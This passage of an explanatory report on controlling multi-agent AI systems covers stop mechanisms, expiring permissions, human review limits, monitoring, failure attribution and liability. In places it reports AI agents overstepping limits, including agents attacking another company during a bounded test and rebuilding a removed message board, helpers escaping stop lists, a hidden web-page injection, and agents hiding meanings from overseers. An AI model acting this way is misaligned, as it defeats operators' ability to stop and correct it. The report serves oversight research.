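2. It returns its last signal to the machine that first gave it work.

In the example below, a coordinator gives a task to agent A, which passes part of it to agent B.

| Event | Coordinator awaits | A owes / awaits | B owes / awaits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A receives its task | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
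| A sends a message to B and goes idle | 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| B receives the message | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| B finishes, and A receives its signal | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| The coordinator receives A's signal | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

After the second event, both agents are idle, but the coordinator is still waiting for a signal, so the operator knows that the work hasn't ended. The second rule ensures that a chain of unreturned signals connects every machine still involved to the coordinator. When the coordinator is waiting for no signals, no such chain is left, so all the work is over. Dijkstra and Scholten also proved the converse, that the coordinator's count reaches zero within a bounded number of steps after the work ends. The scheme works on any network, including one with loops, but it needs one signal for every message.

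Agents fit this scheme if the operator counts everything that can start work. Starting another agent counts as sending it a message. A scheduled task is a message that arrives at a set time, and a queued job is an unanswered message. If an agent has scheduled a fare check for 6 a.m., it should withhold its last signal until the check has run or been cancelled.

The proof assumes that each machine sends a finite number of messages and returns every signal. If an agent crashes, the coordinator waits forever, and the operator can't tell the crash from a delay. It is more dangerous for the coordinator to conclude that the work has finished while agents are still running, which can happen when work spreads outside the counted messages. The booking agent might return its signal while agents it started are still searching, or an agent might find a note in a shared folder and resume work. In July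 2026, OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board within days of losing it.

An operator can use termination detection to learn when work has ended, but not to end it. Suppose it takes a minute to stop 1,000 agents from a list, and 2% of them each start a helper before they are stopped. Those 20 helpers were never on the list, so they keep running. The operator can prevent this by first removing the agents' ability to start others.

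### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than \$460 million because of a fault that began on one of eight servers. The account below comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

The servers ran a router called SMARS, which split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to determine when to stop sending orders. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

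In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one of them missed the eighth server and nobody checked. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag triggered the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after the market had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades, which eventually cost Knight about \$10 million per minute.

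Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't review them. Another part of the order system recorded that customers' orders were complete, but didn't pass this on to SMARS. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but couldn't quickly find the cause because the account held positions from several sources. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so the router kept trading while they looked.

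Then Knight made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders were still written for the new program and carried the flag, which activated Power Peg in the old program now running on those servers.

SMARS followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but the same failure can occur in machine-learning systems because it requires only that components run different versions while receiving the same messages. For example, the assistant's operator might change "retry" in a payment instruction from "charge the card again" to "check whether the first charge succeeded". A tool server that missed the update would charge some clients twice. If the operator then restored the old version on every server while the model copies kept sending "retry" in its new sense, every server would double-charge some clients. A learned component could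 make the mismatch harder to notice, because an outdated model usually gives plausible answers.

Distribution explains only part of Knight's loss. On one machine, the installation would have succeeded or failed for every order, so the cause would have been easier to find. But unused code, unread warnings and the lack of a halt procedure are dangerous on one machine too. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have caught the missed server. Knight also had a \$2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions reached about \$6.65 billion, so at the average rate they would have passed \$2 million in about a second. An automatic stop at that limit would have worked even if nobody understood the fault. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid \$12 million to settle the charges.

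### Rolling back data as well as code

Restoring saved data can create a similar mismatch. Suppose a model copy sends a payment instruction at 10:02, and the operator later restores that copy to its 10:00 state. The tool server has already charged the card, but the restored copy has no record of the payment and sends the instruction again.

One remedy is to restore both components from a consistent snapshot, such as one taken with the Chandy-Lamport algorithm. But the bank isn't part of the snapshot, so the first charge still stands and the server may make a second one. Giving every payment a unique number works better because the server can ignore repeats, provided that the restored copy reuses the same number and the server's list of completed payments survives the rollback.

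Rolling back a learned model means loading an earlier set of parameters, which is quick if the operator saved one. If a client withdraws its bookings from the training data, rolling back removes their influence only if the parameters were saved before the model trained on them. It also discards everything useful the model has learned since that save.

### Permissions that expire

A stop order works only if it reaches the component it is meant to stop. Engineers can remove the need for one by letting a component act only while it holds a permission, often called a lease, that expires after a few minutes unless the component renews it. To stop the component, the operator refuses further renewals, and the component stops when its lease expires, even if no message can reach it.

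The longest possible stopping time follows from three quantities. Let $L$ be the length of the permission, $\kappa$ the largest fraction by which the component's clock can run slow, and $a$ the time its longest action takes. The component counts $L$ from the moment it sends a renewal request. If the operator stops granting renewals at time 0, the component must have sent its last successful request before then, so its permission ends by $L/(1-\kappa)$. It may have begun an action just before that, which gives

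$$T_{\max} = \frac{L}{1-\kappa} + a.$$

If a component's permission lasts five minutes from when it sends the request, and its actions take up to 20 seconds, it stops within about 320 seconds of sending its last approved request. A clock error of one part in a million adds only 0.0003 seconds. If the component counted from the arrival of the reply instead, a delayed reply could extend its permission indefinitely.

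Stopping a system can take longer when agents grant permissions to their helpers. A helper might renew its permission just before its parent's expires, and the helper's own helper might do the same. With four levels of agents and five-minute permissions, the last agent could continue for 20 minutes, plus the time for one action. If no helper's permission can outlast its parent's, the limit returns to about five minutes.

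A faulty component, or an agent trying to finish its task, might keep acting past its expiry time, so the tool servers should check that time before they act. This works only for tools whose owners run the check, so the assistant's operator can cut the booking agent off from its payment server but not from the airlines. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company has been reducing standing privileges, meaning access that lasts until somebody removes it.

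The drawback of expiring permissions is that a failed renewal service stops every component. If components renew their five-minute permissions every minute, the first ones stop four minutes into an outage and all have stopped after five. A ten-minute outage leaves healthy components idle for five to six minutes. Hour-long permissions would keep them running, but would also let a runaway agent act for an hour. Running several renewal servers makes an outage less likely, but then the operator has to tell all of them when a component should be stopped.

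### How many reviewers it takes

Operators often rely on people to approve what agents do. If 1,000 agents each take 30 actions an hour, people must review 30,000 actions an hour. At 30 seconds per review, that requires 250 reviewers working without breaks, or 750 to cover a day in three shifts. Reid and colleagues call the general problem oversight saturation, and warn that it can exist unnoticed long before anything goes wrong.

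The 250 reviewers might not catch much either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so Anthropic also tested how 1,053 paid testers responded to a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Only six of the commands that testers rejected got past the classifier, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

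Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes couldn't damage their own projects, so people with more to lose may be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for an informed decision. For example, a user who approves running a setup script also approves whatever code it contains.

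People may also get worse at oversight the longer they do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect agents to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a task, its human supervisors get less practice and lose track of what is happening, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, in which developers treat a tired reviewer's approval as a sign of success and train on it, and their models learn to present plans that are easy to approve.

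Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow as they happen. Their article is a position paper, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. They recommend rotating reviewers between tasks, having them record their own judgement before they see the agent's, and planting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. Planted errors seem especially useful, because without them an operator may not learn that its reviewers have stopped paying attention until something goes wrong.

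Some evidence suggests that people oversee agents better when they make fewer, larger decisions. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites other Anthropic measurements, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight is conceptual or uses artificial tasks, so little is known about how well people oversee agents at work.

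An automatic filter can reduce the number of reviewers needed. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the 1,000 agents take three dangerous actions an hour. A filter that catches 89% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the safe actions sends about 303 actions an hour to people, which takes two or three reviewers instead of 250. But fewer than one in 100 of the flagged actions is dangerous, so reviewers could easily start approving them out of habit. The filter also misses one dangerous action about every three hours.

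The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

### OpenAI's rules for pausing agents

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced stricter rules for its own research. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

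This rule requires people to justify continuing, which removes one reason for delay. But the pause isn't automatic, and it takes an hour if both steps use their full time. In that hour, the 1,000 agents in the earlier example would take 30,000 actions, and Knight's router did all its damage in 45 minutes.

OpenAI's plans suggest that it sees the same weakness. In its technical report on the incident, it wrote that it was still working on a way to end evaluations when paged staff don't respond, and on tools to halt all evaluations of a given type across the company. It describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as an end goal. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to generate their output.

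OpenAI showed that an operator can pause a large collection of models when it owns the machines they run on. Immediately after the incident, it paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Restarting was slower because engineers had to check each workload separately. On 18 August, about four weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, a significant number of workloads for its Astra model were still on hold.

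### Training on machines with many owners

OpenAI could order those pauses because it controlled the clusters. Several organisations can also train one model together, each on its own machines. In federated learning, whoever runs the server can end the shared run by refusing to send out the next version of the model. But the participants keep the last version they received and can continue training it alone or with one another. If they exchange updates directly, without a server, no single party can stop the whole run.

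For example, 40 organisations might train a model this way, each with a full copy, in a run that needs at least ten participants to make useful progress. Stopping it would mean persuading or forcing 31 of them to leave. If fewer leave, the run continues with the rest, as a Meta training job does when it loses some of its GPUs. Meta can still stop its whole job because it owns all the GPUs. When there are 40 owners, a court order that shuts down one participant has the same effect on the run as a power cut there, and the other 39 can keep training.

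Expiring permissions help little here because each owner can remove the check from the software on its own machines. The owners would be less independent if each held only one slice of the model and nobody kept spare copies, since any of them could then stop the run by leaving. But they would have little reason to choose such a fragile design unless they wanted that power over one another.

Slow connections limit these runs but don't rule them out. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 27 minutes over a 100-megabit connection, compared with 1.6 seconds over a link a thousand times as fast. Participants can make up some of the difference by compressing their updates or by training for longer between exchanges, as in federated learning. Even if all 40 owners agree to stop, each still has a copy of the model and can run it or resume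 training.

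## Finding what caused a failure and who answers for it

An operator who stops the assistant after a wrong payment has to find the cause before switching it back on, or the same payment may go out again. Attribution means finding which component, agent or person caused an outcome. Control over time depends on it, because operators can only repair faults they have located, and a company has less reason to repair its own faults if nobody can hold it to account.

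Suppose the booking agent sometimes books the wrong date. The wasted tickets cost the client companies \$50,000 a year, and the travel company could prevent the errors for \$20,000 a year. If the clients can trace every wasted ticket to the booking agent and claim the money back, the travel company saves \$30,000 a year by preventing the errors. If they can trace only a quarter of the loss, the travel company saves money by leaving the fault alone, because it pays only \$12,500 a year in claims.

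The question "whose fault was it?" can be about technical cause, moral responsibility or legal liability. A technical cause is an event that helped produce the outcome. Moral responsibility depends on what people knew and could reasonably have done. Legal liability is an obligation to pay or face a penalty under a law or contract. Suppose an index machine misses a policy update because its disk fails without warning. The disk failure is the technical cause, and perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the operator may still owe the client money.

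### Testing for causes

An event is usually considered a cause if the outcome would not have happened "but for" that event. Suppose the index supplies last year's travel policy, which allowed hotels, and the safety filter fails to detect that the current policy doesn't. The client then pays \$150 for a hotel by mistake. Either a current document or a working filter would have prevented the payment, so both faults count as causes.

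Now suppose the service has no such filter. The index again supplies last year's policy, and a staff database wrongly lists the employee as a director. Directors get a hotel under either policy, so either fault alone would cause the payment. Correcting only one would not prevent it, so neither passes the "but for" test, although together they fully explain the payment. Lawyers know this problem from the example of two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. Courts often make an exception and treat both fires as causes.

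The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation, avoids this gap. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the faults in the set $S$ are enough to cause the wrong payment, and 0 otherwise. An investigator adds the $n$ faults one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference that each fault makes when it joins:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\right],$$

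where $P_i$ is the set of faults added before fault $i$.

| Order of adding the faults | Payment needs both faults | Either fault is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Old document, then the other fault | The other fault gets 1 | The document gets 1 |
| The other fault, then old document | The document gets 1 | The other fault gets 1 |
| Average | ½ each | ½ each |

The shares always add up to the whole failure, but they are the same in two cases that need different repairs. In the first case, correcting either fault prevents the payment, while in the second the operator must correct both.

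The shares also depend on how the investigator counts the parts. If two companies each run a filter and the payment goes out only when both miss the error, the old document and the two filter failures get equal shares. The document's share falls from a half to a third, although the document is the same. The calculation also ignores who had a duty to check and whether anyone had warned them.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, compared ways of finding the right repairs in 90 artificial four-agent workflows. They replaced suspect messages with correct ones and reran the workflow to find all the smallest sets of repairs that worked. Replacing one message at a time never found the answer when two messages needed repair. Replacing the two messages with the highest Shapley values always worked, but often changed a message that didn't need it. This method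 also took over 3,000 reruns per case on average. Their own method tried single messages and then a selection of pairs, and it found every answer with about 25 reruns. However, the researchers had planted the faults themselves and already had the correct messages, which an operator wouldn't have.

### Naming the agent and the step

An operator usually starts with a log and a wrong result. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could find the cause of a failure from these. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Most of the logs have up to ten steps and come from teams of agents that a program assembled. The rest have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team.

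Three experts labelled each log with the responsible agent and the decisive step. They defined the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming the later steps were then correct too. The labelling took about 84 hours, nearly half an hour per log, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

GPT-4o then tried to match the labels in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly halved the log and kept the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, and going step by step was best for naming the step, with 14.2%. When GPT-4o read the whole log, it named the right step only 8.7% of the time on average, while random guessing would score 11.6%.

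Results improved considerably in 2026. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) present a method called EMFA in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. A language model first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces the final error backwards through the map. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This narrows the search to at most four steps, and the model judges whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked newer models to name the step that caused the failure.

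The table gives the best score in each column, so one row can combine different methods or models.

| | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| The three methods of 2025 | 54.3% | 25.5% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| EMFA | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Newer models, asked directly | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

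EMFA was tested with GPT-4o, the model used in 2025, so its gain is due to the method rather than a newer model. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra had the best results. Their percentages are consistent with a test on 28 long logs and 63 short ones, about half the dataset. With that few long logs, a different result on one of them changes a score by 3.6 points. CHIEF, an earlier 2026 method, has the best score for naming the agent in short logs, at 68.8%.

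Scores may rise further without larger models. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small 7-billion-parameter model. The classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time.

These tests show that attribution is hard, but they provide little evidence about how distribution affects it. In every log, exactly one agent acts at a time, and the steps have a definite order. A long log from a single program would be hard to read in much the same way. The assistant's operator, by contrast, may have missing records and no clear order of events.

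Some of the wrong answers may also be defensible. The hotel payment would not have happened without both an old document and a missed check. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the cause would be the document because it came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would select the filter because it was responsible for catching the error and the payment could still be prevented until the filter failed. When experts in their study labelled steps independently, the agreement score was 0.64 out of 1. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore proposes a test that accepts several perspectives on the same failure.

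Sorting failures into broad categories is easier than finding the step that caused them. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes an AI judge that sorts failures on a software-engineering test into categories, such as errors by the agent and defects in the task. When it could run the code in a sandbox, the best version reached an agreement score of 0.83 with people, compared with 0.93 between people. An operator can probably rely on such a judge to decide which team should investigate, but much less to decide which step to change.

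### Rerunning the failure

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a person labeling a failure from its log can't tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. Changing the suspect step and running the system again gives better evidence. The labels in *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to the 2025 dataset, come from replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error, so the causes of its 12,326 failed runs are known.

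In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) scored diagnoses by whether acting on them fixed the failure. They gave thirteen models 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office and let each model replace one action per run. The software restored the state just before that action, made the change and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. To account for chance, the researchers subtracted the success rate of reruns in which the agent repeated its original action. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

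A model's skill at explaining failures afterwards was a poor predictor of its skill at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures but the worst at preventing them among five models that watched runs live and could step in once.

Some failures cannot be traced to a faulty step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used replay to label failures on a test that scores agents by the final state of a database. In one set, most failures had no decisive action because the agent had left out something it should have done.

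Rerunning a system from a saved state can also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then restored each one and continued with a fixed set of rules. The restored copies had identical checksums, but they took a different course from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies all agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved state had omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that too removed every difference. The final result was the same in every run, even when the course differed.

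That experiment involved one program and no language model. This kind of evidence is considerably harder to get from a distributed system. The assistant's operator would have to restore an index, a filter and several model copies to their states at the same moment, and it can't restore the booking agent or yesterday's fares.

### Records that other companies hold

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent, contextual factors come from the task, tools and information it had, and cognitive errors come from how it observed, reasoned and acted. To test whether a suspected cause is right, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about its tools. For the assistant, several companies each hold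 part of this evidence.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The request's path and the version of each component | An old index or filter handled the request | The operator |
| Training and test records | The model learned the behaviour in training | The model's developer |
| The travel policy and staff list as they stood that day | The information was wrong before it reached the assistant | The client |
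| The booking agent's instructions, reasoning and version | The agent misread the request or had just changed | The travel company |
| Fares and seats on offer at the time | The agent reported an offer that didn't exist | The airlines |

Missing records make it harder to find what caused a failure. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with complete records, including what each agent received and how the system was built. One method identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the system information, those rates fell to 54% and 17%. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of the links between messages from their method, the share of cases in which it found the complete set of repairs fell from 100% to about 55%.

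The assistant's operator has the same problem with the booking agent. The travel company may be slow to share records that would show its own mistake, and it may have good reasons to withhold them, such as other customers' privacy. Privacy rules also slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025, even though they were investigating their own servers.

Public databases of AI incidents fill few of these gaps. Reporting is voluntary, and Ezell and colleagues point out that the databases usually lack sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. They recommend that developers and deployers keep such records and give them to investigators on request, with aviation's detailed accident reports as a model.

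### The problem of many hands

Even a complete record may show that a dozen people at four companies each contributed a little. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging individuals on their own part rather than blaming only the person at the top or everyone equally.

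Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of shared responsibility to software in her 1996 article "Accountability in a Computerized Society". Many people, and often several companies, write a program, which makes it hard to hold any one of them accountable for a failure. She argued that treating bugs as inevitable or blaming the computer makes this harder still. She also distinguished accountability from compensation, since an insurer can pay a victim in full without anyone having to explain what happened.

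In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extended the argument to algorithmic supply chains, in which data passes between companies while a service is running. Each company may know its direct suppliers and customers but little about anyone further along the chain. For example, the assistant's operator knows the travel company but may not know the company that supplies the booking agent's model.

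Gardhouse and colleagues describe a small loss to which several parties contributed. An Anthropic agent running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than \$1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Anthropic had developed the model, the newspaper had deployed it in its offices, and users could easily manipulate the agent's decisions.

Courts have long dealt with cases involving several wrongdoers. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one responsible party, which can then claim a share from the others. Contracts often have a similar effect. The client claims its \$150 from the assistant's operator, which may then claim it from the travel company, so the client doesn't have to work out which component failed.

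The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive goes further for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It applies to software, makes suppliers of defective components liable alongside the product's maker, and lets courts presume a defect if a company refuses to disclose evidence. People can claim for injury and for damage to private property or data, but not for purely financial losses such as the hotel payment.

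This reply resolves the worry about compensation well, but the operator still has to find the cause. It needs evidence about the booking agent to recover its \$150 and to prevent the next wrong payment. Without that evidence, the operator bears the loss, while the travel company may be the only party able to fix the fault. Liability at least gives the operator a reason to demand better records before signing a contract.

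### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns duties according to a company's role. A provider places an AI system on the market, and a deployer uses one in its work. Developers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to companies that build on those models.

The strongest duties apply to high-risk systems, and they provide much of what an investigator needs. Providers must design these systems to record logs automatically and must report serious incidents. Deployers must retain any logs they control for at least six months. A provider and its component suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

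These duties don't apply yet, because in 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products. Even then, they won't cover many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An assistant that books travel probably isn't high-risk, though that could change if a client used it to evaluate employees.

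Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act fits agents poorly. Its rules work best when a system has clear limits at deployment, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company has a distinct role. But an agent can start using new tools or interacting with new agents after its release. Agents also widen the gap between what the model's developer, the system's provider and the deployer each know, so requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve the problem of many hands. Enforcement has a similar weakness, because responsibility is split between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and agents make it less clear which of them is responsible.

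For a service like the assistant, the contract with the travel company therefore matters more than the Act. It can require both companies to log the same identifier for each request and keep those logs for an agreed time, and it can require the travel company to announce every new version of the booking agent. But the contract binds only those two companies, so if the booking agent uses another company's agent to search for fares, the contract gives the operator no right to that company's records.

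## The opposing view: dividing a system can make it easier to control

The contract with the travel company gives the assistant's operator an incomplete record, but the operator can at least log the messages between the two systems. If one large model handled the whole trip, from interpreting the policy to choosing the seat, there would be no messages between those steps to log. The operator would have the employee's question, the answer, any calls to outside tools, and the model's billions of parameters, but couldn't tell from the parameters how the model reached its answer.

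People who think division helps control are usually comparing one large general model with several smaller parts that do the same task. The earlier comparison kept both the model and the task fixed and moved the parts to separate machines. Division can therefore help even if spreading the parts over many machines makes control harder.

### What separate parts offer an operator

Suppose the assistant promises a hotel that the client won't pay for. In the divided version, the operator can look up the four passages that the index returned and find last year's policy among them. If a single model had learned the policy in training, the operator would have no such passages to check. The model can write out its reasoning, and researchers have methods for examining its internal activity, but neither is a reliable substitute yet. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025),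 a Google DeepMind paper, notes that how faithfully such techniques represent what a model is doing remains an open problem.

Separate parts can also have separate permissions. Suppose a hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the employee's calendar to a stranger. A single model that reads web pages, opens calendars and sends email could carry out that instruction. In a divided system, the component that reads the page might have no access to the calendar or the mail server. Tomašev and colleagues cite a system called CaMeL, in which a separate program enforces rules about where data may go. Even if the model tries to follow the hidden instruction, this program stops it from sending the calendar. The program can't stop the page from giving a false room price, because the page is allowed to supply prices.

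Small organisations can do some of this with ordinary tools. Inference Cooperative's *Agentic systems* describes four agents that the co-op runs under separate accounts on its computers. Each agent has its own key, a defined job and a limit on what it can access, and only a person holds the master account.

The third advantage is that the operator can replace one part of the system at a time. The operator can correct the travel policy in the index without retraining anything, whereas retraining a large model to change one rule may alter other answers too. Replacing a learned component is rarely as safe as replacing a machine part, because learned components depend on one another, but it is easier to reverse than retraining the whole system.

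These advantages don't require more than one machine. Five modules on one workstation can log their messages and run under separate accounts. Moving them to separate machines strengthens the barriers between them, since a compromised module can't read another machine's memory, but it also brings back late messages and partial failures. The opposing view therefore mainly supports dividing a system, and only partly supports distributing it across machines.

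### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler made the best-known version of the argument while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers had usually imagined very advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed looking instead at how people produce AI systems and what they use them for. His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, argue that AI systems come from research and development tasks that AI can automate, so AI technology can speed up its own improvement without any single agent rewriting itself. Eventually people could have a service developed for any task they wanted. Drexler argues that this ability to produce new services would itself amount to general intelligence, so nobody would need to build one general agent to get it.

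*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) summarises the idea as services that each deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. "Find the cheapest flight that arrives by noon, within one minute" is such a task. An operator can test the answer, and the work ends when the minute is up. The goal "Keep our travel costs down" has no natural end, and an agent pursuing it might cancel trips, discourage employees from asking for them, or avoid being switched off because it couldn't save money afterwards.

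One reply to Drexler is that competition will push developers to integrate the services, because every handover between them loses information. A model that has the calendar, the policy and the fares at once may detect that the noon meeting has moved, while a flight-search service has only the instruction to arrive by noon. Developers can recover some of this information by training the services together, but training then favours whatever messages improve the result, and people may no longer be able to read them. The operator also finds it harder to say which information a service lacks. Reid and colleagues list related concerns that agents' communication may drift beyond what people can follow and that agents may hide meanings in ordinary-looking text. Critics therefore argue that very capable services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that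 competes with an integrated agent.

The other main reply is that a combination can have a goal that none of its parts has. Suppose one service returns a plan within a minute and a second service carries out one step of it. A short program then sends the result back to the planner and repeats the process until a flight is booked. Each call is bounded, but the loop will keep running as long as no flight is available. A defender of Drexler can answer that somebody wrote the loop and could limit it to 50 steps and \$500. This works well for an operator who owns the loop, but a loop can also form between companies without anyone writing it, as happened with the two booksellers' pricing programs.

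Drexler's picture has proved partly right. Developers mostly built general language models rather than a suite of narrow systems, but operators often use those models through short, separate calls that resemble his services. However, a bounded task doesn't limit what the model performing it can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had a bounded task, a cybersecurity test, and hundreds of them attacked another company during it. The limits therefore have to apply to the actions a system can take as well as to the wording of its task.

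### Three checkers

Division also lets an operator have work checked more than once. Suppose three safety filters each judge one payment in ten wrongly, and the operator follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8\%.$$

Adding two filters and taking a majority vote removes nearly three quarters of the errors if the three filters err independently. If they always err on the same payments, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the operator has paid for two filters that don't reduce errors.

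Real filters are likely to fall between making identical errors and making independent ones. Suppose the three filters behave like one filter on a share $c$ of payments and err independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong with probability $0.1c + 0.028(1-c)$.

| Share of payments on which the filters act as one | Chance that a second filter errs when the first does | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
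| 0 | 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 32.5% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 55% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

The majority can be wrong more than ten per cent of the time. Among 100 payments, filters A and B could both be wrong on five, A and C on another five, and B and C on five more. Each filter would then be wrong on ten payments, but the majority would be wrong on fifteen.

An operator who worries more about wrong payments than about delays can block a payment whenever any filter flags it. If the filters' errors are independent, only 0.1% of bad payments get through, but the filters also block 27.1% of good ones. If the errors always coincide, both figures are 10%.

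The benefit of dividing a system then depends on how often different models fail together. The comparison in which two models' wrong answers matched about 60% of the time comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues. Chance alone would give a third, since four options leave three wrong answers. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues similarly found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

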